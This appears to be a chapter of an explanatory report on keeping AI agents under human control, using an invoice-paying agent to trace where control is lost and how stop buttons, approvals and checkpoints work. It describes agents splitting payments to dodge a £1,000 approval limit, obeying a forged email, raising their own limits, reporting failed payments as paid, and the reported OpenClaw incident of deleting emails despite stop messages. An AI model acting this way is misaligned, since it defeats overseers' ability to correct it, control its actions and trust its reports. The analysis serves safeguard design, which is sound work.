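The cap also limits how many chances an agent has to get a wrong answer past an imperfect check. Suppose a check mistakenly approves 5 per cent of wrong answers, and its mistakes are independent. After ten different wrong answers, the probability that it has approved at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. With no limit on attempts, an agent that never finds the right answer is almost certain to have a wrong one approved eventually.

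## Where in an agent's architecture can human control be lost?

A completion check governs whether an agent may end its run, but the agent makes many other decisions before it gets that far. Suppose the accounts manager of a small company gives an agent 60 overdue supplier invoices and the instruction "Clear the backlog by Friday." The agent can read the shared mailbox, edit the accounts and make payments. The manager sets two rules:

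- She must approve any payment above £1,000. The payment tool enforces this in code.
- If a supplier's bank details have changed, she will phone the supplier before the agent pays. This rule appears only in the agent's instructions.

By Friday, the agent might have paid every invoice and ended its run, but sent one payment to a fraudster who had emailed new bank details. The run would still have passed a check for unpaid invoices alone. Whether the manager was in control depends on how control is defined.

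### What counts as losing control

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, distinguishes passive from active loss of control. In the passive form, people delegate important decisions to AI systems that are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight. In the active form, the systems behave in ways that undermine human control. Researchers have paid most attention to active loss of control that nobody intended.

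In the invoice example, the manager loses control passively if she starts approving payments without opening the invoices. The loss would be active if the agent deleted a failed payment from its log to keep her from halting the run. Passive loss requires no special ability or motive in the system, so it can occur with very ordinary agents.

The manager can still switch the agent off in both examples, so neither would meet the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts this high threshold to reserve emergency measures for catastrophic cases. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also requires that there be no clear path to regaining control, and its definition includes both passive and active loss of control.

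Other definitions set a lower threshold. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *Signals in the Noise* (2026) treats loss of control as a matter of degree and counts even a chatbot that bypasses a guardrail as a technical case of it.

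*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no common definition in AI or in other safety-critical industries. Its own scale combines severity with persistence, which is how hard the consequences are to interrupt. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, summarise its three degrees:

- Deviation has low severity and low persistence.
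- Bounded loss of control has high severity but low persistence.
- Strict loss of control has high severity and high persistence.

One misdirected payment would be a deviation. A high threshold makes sense for planning emergency responses, but it doesn't help a developer find an agent's weak points, because the early failures all fall below it.

### Control as the ability to set and reach goals

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, start from what people can still do, instead of from what the AI system does. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The goals must not be a foregone conclusion, so nobody controls the sunrise by wanting it to happen. Control in this sense has four requirements:

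1. People can set goals and change them later.
2. They have a working control loop, in which they sense what is happening, decide what to do and intervene.
3. They have enough capacity to deal with whatever disturbs their plans. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called this requisite variety.
4. The goals of the parts agree sufficiently with the goals of the whole.

Because of the third requirement, a careful manager can lose control without making a bad decision. If she can check 20 payments an hour and the agent submits 200, most will wait or go through unchecked. Chin and colleagues give the example of courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence, which lose some control over their work even though no AI system has gained any.

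Control also depends on whose goals are considered and at what level of detail. The manager can control whether her suppliers receive the right amount, even if the agent chooses the order of payment.

This definition and the EU's can give opposite answers. If the manager can direct the agent and shut it down at any time but doesn't notice that it is paying the wrong accounts, she has the abilities the EU definition names but isn't reliably achieving her goal. If the agent pays everyone correctly but has no working off switch, she has already lost control under the EU definition. Under Chin and colleagues' definition, she is in control of the payments for as long as she still wants them made that way.

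Chin and colleagues leave the meaning of "plausibly" and "reliably" to context, so two people could apply their definition to the same office and disagree. The definition is also broad enough to cover damage from a faulty spreadsheet. But under it, a person can lose control at one point in an agent's loop and keep it at another, a distinction that a single threshold for the whole system would not capture.

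### What the existing taxonomies sort

Nowaczyk sorts agents by their components and the interfaces between them. A goal manager turns a request into a precise objective, a planner proposes steps, a tool router chooses the tools, and an executor calls them. The design also includes memory, verifiers, a safety monitor and a record of events. Nowaczyk also groups agents into five families (tool-using, memory-augmented, planning and self-improving, multi-agent, and embodied or web agents) and lists the typical failures of each.

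Developers can use Nowaczyk's taxonomy to decide where to put checks. In Nowaczyk's example, an agent diagnoses faults in a fleet of electric vehicles. It may read data and run simulations freely, but it can only issue commands that are reversible and limited in size. If any check fails, it takes no action and alerts a person. The taxonomy doesn't specify who should make each decision, since an agent could use the same executor whether its manager approves every payment or none. Nowaczyk argues from design principles and reports no experiment.

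Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, sort systems by what they may change about themselves while running:

- At Level 1, the system follows a fixed policy.
- At Level 2, it changes its memory and parameters.
- At Level 3, it chooses among predefined tools and strategies.
- At Level 4, it changes how the parts of its workflow connect.
- At Level 5, it revises its own goals and design.

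Each level includes the powers of the levels below it. Eslami and Yu call this authority "agency" and distinguish it from "autonomy", the ability to operate without outside intervention. By their definitions, a thermostat with a fixed rule is autonomous but has no agency.

They also derive a condition under which such a system is stable, meaning that it returns to its target after a disturbance. For the case they simulate, the condition is

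γ > *L*ρ + βτ + (ln ν)/*T*

Here γ is the rate at which the system recovers when it makes no changes to itself. On the right, ρ is how fast it adapts its parameters, τ is the total delay, *T* is the average time between changes of strategy, and ν limits how much one such change can disturb the system. *L* and β convert the adaptation speed and the delay into the same units as γ.

In the stable simulation, the limit γ is 0.609 and the three terms are 0.120, 0.075 and 0.197, which add up to 0.392. If one engineer raises the adaptation speed from 0.15 to 0.4, the total becomes 0.592, which is still within the limit. If another engineer instead lets the system change strategy every 2.2 seconds rather than every 4, the total is 0.553, also within the limit. If both make their changes, the total is 0.753 and the guarantee no longer holds, even though each engineer could have tested their own change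 and found it safe.

A system that exceeds the limit may still be stable, because staying within the limit is sufficient for stability but not necessary. Eslami and Yu's unstable simulation gives little information about where the true boundary lies, since its three terms add up to almost nine times the limit. They tested only small simulated control systems, with no language model, and set the ambiguity of language to zero. Nobody can yet calculate this sum for the invoice agent. The result is still a reason to review changes to an agent together instead of one at a time.

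*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts agents by the user's role. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and can take over the agent's work at any time. A consultant gives feedback while the agent leads. An approver responds only when the agent needs a decision, and an observer can only monitor the agent.

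Feng and colleagues illustrate these levels with one research request, keeping the model, tools and environment the same, which shows that a capable agent doesn't have to be autonomous. They also separate autonomy from the range of tools. An agent with only a calculator may run all day without supervision, while an agent with many tools may ask before every step.

Later descriptions of the approver's role differ on when the agent should involve the user. In *Defining AI Agents* (2026), it does so when it meets an obstacle that it can't resolve. In *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), it does so in specified risk scenarios. The manager still decides when she is asked if she has specified that changed bank details require her approval. An agent that asks only when it is stuck makes that decision itself, and it may not recognise the fraudulent email as an obstacle.

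Feng and colleagues' levels are a design proposal, and TrustX's adoption of them doesn't test whether they predict harm. A single level can also hide differences within one agent. The manager may collaborate on the plan but have no say in what the agent remembers. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as the developer's choice, but users can change it too, for example by switching to automatic approval in Claude Code.

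Lists of failure modes classify failures by what goes wrong. Nowaczyk refers developers to OWASP for threats such as data poisoning and prompt injection (hostile instructions in text that the model reads). Chin and colleagues report that the Institute for Security and Technology proposes seven indicators of loss of control, including deception, unauthorised acquisition of resources and drift in a model's behaviour. Cemri and colleagues' failure types have a firmer basis in observation because they come from recorded runs, but they concern failed tasks more than lost control.

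Such lists help testers decide what to look for, but one failure may involve several components. A hostile instruction can arrive by email, enter the agent's memory and affect a payment that a sub-agent makes days later. Labelling this failure "prompt injection" doesn't identify at which of these points a person should have been able to intervene.

### Following the invoices round the loop

The table follows the invoice agent through eight points at which a decision can pass from the manager to the system.

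| Point in the loop | Decision that passes to the system | How control can fail | What would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | What "clear the backlog" means | The agent empties the queue by archiving disputed invoices | The number of open invoices falls, but the company still owes the money |
| Planning | Which steps to take, and in what order | The agent pays an £1,800 invoice in two parts of £900 | Several payments to one supplier fall just below the limit |
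| Tools and permissions | Which actions to take in the company's name | A forged email leads the agent to change a supplier's bank details | Money goes to an account the company has never used |
| Memory and its compression | What later steps take into account | A summary omits the rule about phoning suppliers | The original instructions contain a rule that the summary lacks |
| Self-evaluation | Whether the work is good enough | The agent reports a rejected payment as paid | The report and the bank statement disagree |
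| Delegation | Who does the work, and with what authority | A sub-agent receives payment rights but not the rules | The record of an approval names an agent instead of a person |
| The agent's own settings | Which rules apply to later decisions | The agent raises the approval limit to £2,000 to save time | The settings differ from those the manager approved |
| Stopping | When the work is over | The agent goes on to next month's invoices | Payments continue after the report of completion |

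Most of these signs appear only when someone compares the agent's account with another record.

**Setting the goal.** Uuk and colleagues use the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's distinction between types of control, which differ in how much of the goal is left to the system. Under explicit control, the agent follows the order literally, so archiving every invoice would count as clearing the backlog. Under implicit control, it applies common sense. Under intention-based control, it works from a model of what the manager wants. Under delegated control, it acts on what it believes she would approve of, without waiting for an order. More interpretation prevents absurdly literal results but makes the agent's behaviour harder to predict.

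The manager can keep more control over this decision by giving a goal she can measure, such as "pay each valid invoice once and list the disputed ones". She also needs a way to change the goal. If a supplier goes bankrupt on Wednesday, her new instruction has to reach the plan the agent is already carrying out.

**Planning.** Both £900 payments comply with the £1,000 rule because the payment tool checks each payment separately. The tool would have to add up all payments for the same invoice to enforce what the manager meant. Nowaczyk describes a design called ReWOO in which the model writes the whole plan before any tool runs, with placeholders for the results. The manager could also catch the split by reading this plan, and reject it before any money moved.

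The manager's approval covers only the plan she saw. If the agent re-plans after every result, it may soon be following a plan nobody has approved. Nowaczyk recommends that an agent keep to its plan until a defined trigger occurs, such as a failed precondition. The harness can then ask for a new approval whenever the plan changes, although frequent requests would exhaust her capacity to check them.

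**Tools and permissions.** Nowaczyk recommends checking the format of every tool call and giving each tool only the permissions it needs. A format check would reject a payment with no amount but not a payment to the fraudster, whose account number is valid. Narrow permissions give more protection here. If the agent can pay suppliers but cannot edit their bank details, the forged email may mislead the model without redirecting any money.

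If the agent needs to edit supplier records, the harness can show the manager the old and new account numbers side by side and wait for her approval. The harness should also add passwords when it makes a tool call, so they never appear in the model's input and the model cannot repeat them in an email.

**Memory compression.** When the harness replaces a long conversation with a summary, the rule about phoning suppliers can disappear without anyone deciding to drop it. Suppose that each compression independently has a 98 per cent chance of keeping the rule, and that a lost rule never comes back. The probability that the rule survives 20 compressions is then 0.98²⁰, or about 67 per cent.

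Nowaczyk advises checking summaries against their sources and linking them to the full log. For a fixed rule, a simpler option is that the harness could reinsert the manager's original instructions after every compression. The £1,000 limit doesn't have this problem because it is part of the payment tool, not the model's memory.

An agent can also store false or outdated information in its memory. For example, it might record an email's claim that "your manager has already confirmed our new account by phone" as a fact. Nowaczyk therefore recommends recording the source of every stored item and quarantining outside text until someone has checked it. Even correct information needs an expiry condition, since last year's bank details may no longer be valid.

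**Self-evaluation.** Agents often report success on failed tasks, which does more damage when the manager has no other source of information. In Chin and colleagues' terms, her sensing has failed, so she may make sensible decisions based on false information. If she reads "58 invoices paid, 2 disputed", she has no reason to look for the rejected payment. A program that compares the agent's list with the bank statement gives her an independent check, provided the agent can't edit the statement or the program.

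**Delegation.** Feng and colleagues define a user as whoever first requests an agent's services, which can be another agent. If the invoice agent starts a sub-agent to chase missing documents, the invoice agent is the sub-agent's user and may also be its approver. The sub-agent could then qualify as an agent with an approving user even though no person has seen any of its requests.

The harness can prevent this by requiring a named person to give certain approvals, no matter how many agents are in between. Nowaczyk also recommends tying permissions to fixed roles and preventing agents from changing role during a run. In the invoice example, the sub-agent needs to read emails but not to make payments. If it does receive payment rights, the manager's restrictions must also apply to it.

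**The agent's own settings.** The earlier decisions concern the invoices, while a decision to change the agent's settings changes the rules for all later decisions. If the £1,000 limit is in a file that the agent can edit, it holds only until the agent changes it. Similarly, the termination proof for a capped loop assumes that nothing raises the step cap during the run, but a coding agent with access to its own harness might be able to raise it. These settings should therefore be stored where the agent has no write permission.

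Some agents need to change parts of their own configuration, for example to choose a cheaper model for simple invoices. Nowaczyk recommends recording digests of the prompts, policies and tool versions in use. A program can compare these digests with the approved ones before each payment and stop if they differ. This check detects altered files, but not changes in behaviour caused by the agent's notes.

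**Stopping.** When the agent ends its own run, it also decides what the task included. If ten new invoices arrive on Thursday, the agent could reasonably include or ignore them, so the manager should specify which invoices count. Nowaczyk recommends that the harness record why each run stopped. Bhardwaj and colleagues similarly use different labels for exhausted budgets and finished work. The manager's power to halt the run from outside depends on parts of the system that are separate from the agent's stopping rule.

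### Does risk rise with autonomy?

Mitchell and colleagues argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that risks to people increase as users cede more control to an agent. They reviewed recent agent research and products, comparing the benefits and risks for different human values. They conclude that developers should avoid full autonomy and that systems that keep some human control offer a better balance of risk and benefit.

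This argument is plausible because a person has a chance to catch a mistake when an agent asks before acting. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report makes a similar point, that greater autonomy makes it harder for people to intervene before a failure causes harm.

Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, reach the same conclusion with 12 arguments and replies to 6 objections. But they define a fully autonomous system as one that can develop its own objectives and has no responsible human oversight, which makes it less surprising that they find such systems need more oversight.

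The taxonomies suggest that where limits are placed can matter more than the level of autonomy. Feng and colleagues' calculator agent is highly autonomous but can do little harm. Nowaczyk's vehicle agent can act without a person in some cases because its commands are reversible and capped.

A simple estimate shows how the two arguments fit together. Suppose the agent makes *n* payments, each is wrong with probability *p*, the manager catches a share *c* of the wrong ones, and no payment can lose more than *M*. The expected loss is then at most

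*n* × *p* × (1 − *c*) × *M*

More autonomy lowers *c*, while a limit on payments lowers *M*. With 60 payments and an error rate of 0.5 per cent, the agent makes 0.3 wrong payments on average. The other figures here are also invented for illustration:

- If the manager approves every payment and catches 80 per cent of the errors, but a single payment could take the whole £50,000 in the account, the expected loss is at most £3,000.
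- If she approves nothing but the tool refuses any payment above £1,000, it is at most £300.
- If she approves every payment and the tool also enforces that maximum, it is at most £60.

The agent in the second case is more autonomous than the one in the first, but it exposes the company to a tenth of the loss. The second and third cases have the same limit, and the less autonomous agent is safer, which supports the claim by Mitchell and colleagues. Their claim holds when everything else is equal, but agents in use usually differ in their permissions as well as their autonomy.

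If the manager in the first case passively loses control by starting to approve payments without reading them, *c* falls to zero and the maximum expected loss rises to £15,000. She is still officially an approver, so a risk assessment based only on her role would miss the change.

The reply doesn't justify fully autonomous agents, which Mitchell and colleagues object to most. They define these as systems that can write and execute their own code beyond predefined constraints. Such an agent might remove the payment limit, so *M* would no longer have a known value. Nowaczyk's design would also exclude such agents, because it only lets the model propose actions. The disagreement is about how much human involvement agents still need when they stay within enforced limits.

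None of these works compares harm across agents with the same limits but different levels of autonomy, or with the same autonomy but different limits. Limits also protect only against harms that someone foresaw. The £1,000 rule reduces the damage from a single fraudulent payment, but it wouldn't stop the agent from sending a supplier's confidential prices to a competitor. A manager who reads the agent's emails before they go out might catch that, even if she had never thought to forbid it.

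## Can a person stop an agent while it is running?

Suppose the accounts manager from the invoice example sees the agent paying an account she doesn't recognise and presses stop. In most designs the run will end soon afterwards, but that won't bring back the money already sent. Depending on what the button does, one more payment may also go out first, and a sub-agent may carry on working.

### What happens after someone presses stop

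A stop button often just sets a flag, which the harness checks once per step:

```
while steps < MAX_STEPS:
    if stop_requested:
        return "stopped by user"
    reply = model(context)
    steps = steps + 1
    context = context + reply
    if reply contains no tool call:
        return reply
    result = run_tool(reply.tool_call)
    context = context + result
return "step limit reached"
```

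Suppose the model call takes three seconds and the payment takes two. If the manager presses the button just after the check, the harness doesn't check the flag again for five seconds, and the payment goes out. Another check just before `run_tool` would catch a press during the model call. But once the tool call has started, the request may already have reached the bank. The harness can stop waiting for the bank's reply, but then it has no record of whether the payment went through.

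Whether a person can stop an agent in time also depends on how much the agent does in each tool call. If it pays 60 invoices one at a time, the harness can stop it between payments. If it writes a script that pays all 60 and runs it in a single tool call, the harness can't stop the payments partway through unless it can also end the running script.

Frameworks let developers choose between stopping an agent immediately and stopping it gracefully. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, cancelling a streamed run ends it at once by default, but a setting lets the current turn finish first. Microsoft's *autogen_agentchat.conditions* describes `ExternalTermination`, a stopping rule in AutoGen that an outside program can switch on. The developer has to join this rule to the others with "or". AutoGen also has a cancellation token that ends the task immediately, but Microsoft's *autogen_agentchat.teams* warns that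 the token may leave the group of agents in an inconsistent state, and recommends `ExternalTermination` for a graceful stop. The framework in CloudWeGo's *Agent Cancel and TurnLoop Quick Start* can wait for a safe point to cancel, then cancel immediately if the wait lasts too long.

Ending the loop that the manager is watching may not end the work it started. Anthropic's release notes for Claude Code list a fix that keeps background tasks running when the agent that started them finishes a turn. Programmers want this for a long build, but an agent that looks idle may still have work in progress. A complete stop therefore has to include every sub-agent and background job.

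### Messages, pauses, ended processes and withdrawn permissions

People use the word "stop" for four different interventions:

| Intervention | What it depends on | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| A message asking the model to stop | The message reaches the model in time, and the model then requests no more actions | Everything |
| A pause enforced by the harness | The harness is working and checks for the request | A tool call already under way, and any jobs the harness doesn't track |
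| Ending the process | Someone can reach the machine and find every process, and nothing restarts them | Jobs on other machines, and requests already sent |
| Withdrawing permissions | The outside service checks the agent's credentials at each request | The loop itself, and anything the agent can do with other credentials |

A message is the weakest of these ways to stop an agent because it only adds text to the model's context. The harness may hold it until the current run ends or add it to the next model call. Either way, stopping the agent depends on the model's output, which the manager no longer trusts. A pause in the harness works whatever the model outputs, unless the harness itself has frozen.

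A person can end the process even if the harness has frozen. But a server may be set to restart the program automatically, and some agents then resume their tasks. OpenClaw's *v2026.9.2* (2026), a release of an open-source personal agent, resumes eligible interrupted tasks after a restart. This protects work from a crash, but someone who ended the process to stop a task should check that the task hasn't resumed.

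If the manager asks the bank to cancel the agent's access, the bank refuses further payments from the agent and from any sub-agent that uses the same credentials. The loop can keep running and using LLM tokens, but it can no longer spend money through that account. The refusal may be delayed, because some services issue access tokens that stay valid until they expire, perhaps an hour later, even if the owner has cancelled the agent's access.

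### The agent that kept deleting email

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, posted that OpenClaw had deleted hundreds of her emails while she was telling it to stop. 404 Media (*Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete Her Inbox*) and many other outlets reported the incident. Their coverage relies on her posts and screenshots, so it documents her account but doesn't independently establish what happened inside the software.

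By her account, she asked the agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, but told it "don't action until I tell you to". Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that this had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. According to The Indian Express' *When AI agents misfire*, on her real inbox the agent announced a "nuclear option" of trashing everything from before 15 February that wasn't on its list of emails to keep.

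Yue messaged the agent from her phone, telling it to stop. Root.cz's *OpenClaw začal mazat inbox ředitelce pro bezpečnost AI v Metě* gives her messages as "do not do that", "stop, don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept deleting emails until she ran to the Mac mini hosting it and ended its processes.

Her explanation of the cause is an inference. She wrote that the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the harness compresses the conversation, and that the agent lost her original instruction during compaction. She had tried beforehand to delete every instruction to "be proactive" from the agent's files, but acknowledged that she might have missed one.

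Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* reports that when she later asked the agent whether it remembered her rule, it replied that it did and that it had violated it. This reply is poor evidence for or against the compaction theory, though it seems to contradict it. Her question restated the rule, so the model could have given the same answer even if no trace of her original instruction remained.

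Compaction would explain why the deletions began, but it doesn't readily explain why three new messages failed to stop them. Part of the reason may be how the harness recognised a request to stop. Commenters told Yue that OpenClaw had a built-in response to a plain "stop", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. Within days of her post, a test release by OpenClaw (2026) added "stop openclaw" and the exact phrase "do not do that" to the messages that stop a run.

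Two of Yue's three messages match those additions. If her version didn't yet recognise them, the harness would have passed them to the model as ordinary messages, whereas a message containing only "stop" would have ended the run. The timing and wording support this reconstruction but don't prove it.

Even after the change, OpenClaw acts on a stop phrase only when it is the whole message. This is sensible because otherwise a request for directions to a bus stop would end the run. But a person in a panic may not remember the right phrase, and they wouldn't need to if they had a button that signaled the harness directly.

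### Approval before an action

A stop button helps only if someone notices the problem in time. With an approval request, a payment waits until a manager answers, so it isn't made while she is away.

In LangGraph, a developer can place such a request anywhere in the program. LangChain documents the sequence:

1. The node (a unit of the agent's program) calls `interrupt()` with a question, such as "Pay this supplier £1,800?"
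2. LangGraph suspends the run and saves its state.
3. The run waits, without a time limit, until a program resumes it with the person's answer.
4. LangGraph runs the node again from its first line, and this time `interrupt()` returns the answer.

Because the node starts again from the top, everything before the request happens twice. Consider this version of the payment step:

```
def pay(invoice):
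    email_supplier("Your payment is on its way")
    approved = interrupt("Pay this invoice?")
    if approved:
        send_payment(invoice)
```

The supplier gets one email before the manager has seen the request and another after she answers, even if she refuses the payment. The developer can fix this by moving the email below `send_payment`, so that it goes out only after an approved payment.

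Ordinary error handling can also disable the pause. LangGraph pauses the run by raising a special exception, so code that catches every exception will catch this one too, and the request never reaches the manager.

The facts can also change during a long wait for approval. If the agent proposes a payment on Friday and the manager approves it on Monday, a colleague may have paid the invoice by hand in between. LangChain therefore advises developers to recheck the outside facts after the approval and before the action. OpenAI's SDK has a similar pause. OpenAI's *Results and state* describes how the SDK returns the pending approvals with a snapshot from which the run can resume.

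### What a checkpoint can restore

LangGraph can continue a paused run from its saved state, but loading an earlier state doesn't cancel a payment the agent has already made. Claude Code saves a checkpoint of the code before each user prompt so that the user can undo mistakes by restoring the files, the conversation or both.

According to Anthropic's documentation, rewinding reverses only edits made with Claude Code's own file-editing tools, so it can't restore a folder that the agent deleted with a shell command. Most edits by sub-agents also stay in place, and changes that the user or another session made to other files normally do too. Claude Code keeps snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints and by default deletes a session's snapshots about 30 days after saving the last one. Anthropic advises users to keep using version control such as Git for permanent history.

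The checkpoints can also be too coarse because they are tied to the user's prompts. If one prompt leads to 50 edits and the 40th is a mistake, rewinding to that prompt removes all 50, including the 39 good edits that came before it.

### Why a half-finished job can be worse than a finished one

Suppose the company changes its accounting software, and the agent moves 60 unpaid invoices from the old system to the new one. For each invoice, it deletes the old entry and then creates a new one. The manager presses stop just after the agent has deleted the 26th entry:

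| Moment | Invoices in the old system | Invoices in the new system | Invoices in neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the run | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| When the manager presses stop | 34 | 25 | 1 |
| If the run had finished | 0 | 60 | 0 |

A single system shows everything the company owes before the run starts and after it finishes. The interrupted run leaves two incomplete lists and an invoice that is in neither, so someone has to compare the lists by hand to find out what is missing. If the manager stopped the run because the new system was the wrong choice, stopping it also did not restore the old arrangement.

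Reordering the work removes most of the danger. The agent can copy all 60 invoices first and delete the old entries only after a program has compared the two lists. Stopping the agent during the copying then leaves the old list complete, and at worst the new system ends up with some duplicates.

If both lists are in one database, the developer can use a transaction, a group of changes that the database applies either completely or not at all. If someone stops the agent before the transaction ends, all 60 invoices stay where they were. Two separate systems usually can't share a transaction, so the harness needs a compensating action for each change, such as deleting the new copy or restoring the old entry. Nowaczyk recommends both methods for the part of an agent that executes tool calls.

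Nowaczyk also recommends idempotency keys, which help when a person stops the agent in the middle of a payment. The harness attaches a unique code to the payment request. If nobody knows whether the payment went through, the harness can send the request again with the same code, and a bank that supports such keys will pay only once.

Actions that can't be properly undone, such as sending an email, are best left until the agent has finished and checked all the work it could still undo.

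These measures also make it easier to choose between stopping an agent quickly and stopping it cleanly. An agent that is paying a fraudster should stop immediately, but one that is halfway through transferring records may do less damage if it finishes the current record. If every step leaves the data in a usable state, the manager can stop the agent without first working out which case applies.

### How people supervise agents in practice

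Anthropic's study of Claude Code suggests that people change how they supervise as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions auto-approve every action in about 20 per cent of sessions, roughly half the share among users with 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic interprets this to mean that new users check each action before it happens, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something needs correcting.

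This is plausible, but the data compare users at different stages and don't isolate the effect of experience. The figures on automatic approval cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing from the start to let an agent run.

A higher interruption rate also does not mean that people are catching more dangerous actions. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to give the agent missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent). In another 17 per cent, the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. Some people had received enough help (7 per cent) or wanted to take the next step themselves (7 per cent). Most of these interruptions were ordinary steering, though some of the corrections may have stopped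 dangerous actions.

People seem to supervise agents less on harder tasks. On Anthropic's public API, 87 per cent of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67 per cent on highly complex ones. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Anthropic's own staff also intervened less over time, from an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 to 3.3 in December. The agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same period, so they may have had less to correct.

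Across nearly a million tool calls, 80 per cent appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, 73 per cent appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic's researchers couldn't inspect the underlying data by hand. Some of the actions may have been simulations. The figures count tool calls instead of runs, so if 0.8 per cent of calls are irreversible, a run of 100 calls includes 0.8 irreversible actions on average.

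### Do people read what they approve?

*Starting from a 97% Approval Rate* (2026), a blog post that cites Anthropic's data, reports that users approved 97 per cent of requests to run a single command, and describes confirmation prompts as rubber stamps. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* gives a 93 per cent approval rate and also argues that human review is weaker than it looks.

An approval rate doesn't show whether a user is catching harmful requests. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 30 are harmful. A careful user who rejects only those 30 has an approval rate of 97 per cent. A user who reads nothing and rejects 30 at random has the same rate, but stops only about one of the harmful requests.

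The blog post contrasts the 97 per cent with a higher rejection rate for whole plans. A plan contains more to object to than a single command, so the higher rate doesn't necessarily mean that people pay more attention to plans. If users rejected each step independently with a probability of 3 per cent, they would object to something in about 26 per cent of ten-step plans (1 − 0.97¹⁰) without reading them any more carefully.

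It's reasonable to think that frequent approval requests make people less attentive, but neither approval rate comes from an experiment that could show how large the effect is or how many requests it takes. To measure that, researchers would have to plant harmful requests among harmless ones, vary how often requests appear, and count how many of the harmful ones people reject.

Developers can reduce the number of prompts without waiting for that answer. If an agent made 1,000 tool calls and the harness asked only about the irreversible ones, Anthropic's figure of 0.8 per cent would mean about eight prompts, which the manager could realistically read. However, the harness would have to recognise irreversible actions before they happened, and any it mislabelled would go ahead without a prompt.

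## Would guaranteed termination keep an agent under human control?

Approval prompts and stop buttons work only if a person is paying attention. A step limit ends the invoice agent's run even if the accounts manager has gone home. This is the best practical argument for guaranteed termination as a means of control. The agent stops by default, and a person can read a complete record of what it did before deciding whether to restart it.

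Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) make a more ambitious, mathematical case in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They argue that developers should build AI systems that always halt, because it is then possible to check whether a system is aligned, meaning it does what its designers intended.

### From halting to alignment

The argument assumes that developers have already written down what counts as acceptable behaviour, in the form of a program called a judge. The judge *J*(*i*, *o*) takes a system's input *i* and output *o* and returns true or false. The argument then runs as follows:

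1. A system is aligned if the judge accepts its output for every input.
2. No general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary system is aligned. This follows from Rice's theorem, because some systems are aligned in this sense and others aren't.
3. Developers don't have to use arbitrary systems. They can start with a finite set of parts that they have proved to be aligned, and combine them only in ways that preserve alignment. Every system they build this way is aligned.
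4. The judge can assess an output only if there is one, and a system that runs forever may never produce it.
5. Developers should therefore build systems from verified parts and make sure that they halt.

If a system always halts and every input is *L* bits long, a tester can run it on all 2^*L* inputs and judge each output. This is feasible only for tiny inputs. A computer that tested a billion billion inputs per second would need about two weeks for *L* = 80. A 100-character email has about 800 bits, which allows more than 10^240 possible emails.

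Melo and colleagues therefore prefer a filter. The judge assesses each output as the system produces it, and the program replaces any rejected output with a default that the judge accepts. The filtered system is aligned by construction, as long as the model and the judge both halt. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that writing the judge is the hard part.

They also acknowledge that halting doesn't make a system aligned, since a program could delete every invoice and then halt. They claim that halting makes alignment decidable, but this needs a further condition. For example, an agent could receive a number *n*, run another program *P* for *n* steps, and return something harmful if *P* has halted by then and something harmless otherwise. This agent halts on every input, but it is aligned only if *P* never halts. A method that could decide whether any such agent is aligned would solve the halting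 problem.

The 2^*L* example avoids this difficulty because its fixed input length leaves only finitely many cases. A harness can do the same by limiting both the number of steps and the length of every tool result, although nobody could check all the cases in practice.

Melo and colleagues point out that the guarantee fails in loops. A single model call halts because the software limits the length of its output. An agent that keeps calling the model may not halt, and a judge written for single outputs doesn't cover the whole run. Such a judge could accept each of the two £900 payments that together evade the manager's £1,000 rule. The agent needs a limit on the whole loop and a judge that takes earlier actions into account.

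### Agents that change themselves

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies directly to Melo and colleagues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. He accepts that a fixed, finite system can be checked in principle, but argues that this doesn't extend to all finite systems or to a system that rewrites itself.

The point about all finite systems rests on Trakhtenbrot's theorem, which shows that no program can list every logical statement that is true in all finite structures. This is a weak objection to building from verified parts, because a developer only needs a guarantee for the system she deploys.

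Self-modification is a more serious problem, since some coding agents can edit their own harness. Gumbau Mezquita proves that, for certain kinds of modification, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the modification changes the program's safety status. He concludes that no algorithm can decide whether a program known to be safe will still be safe after it is modified.

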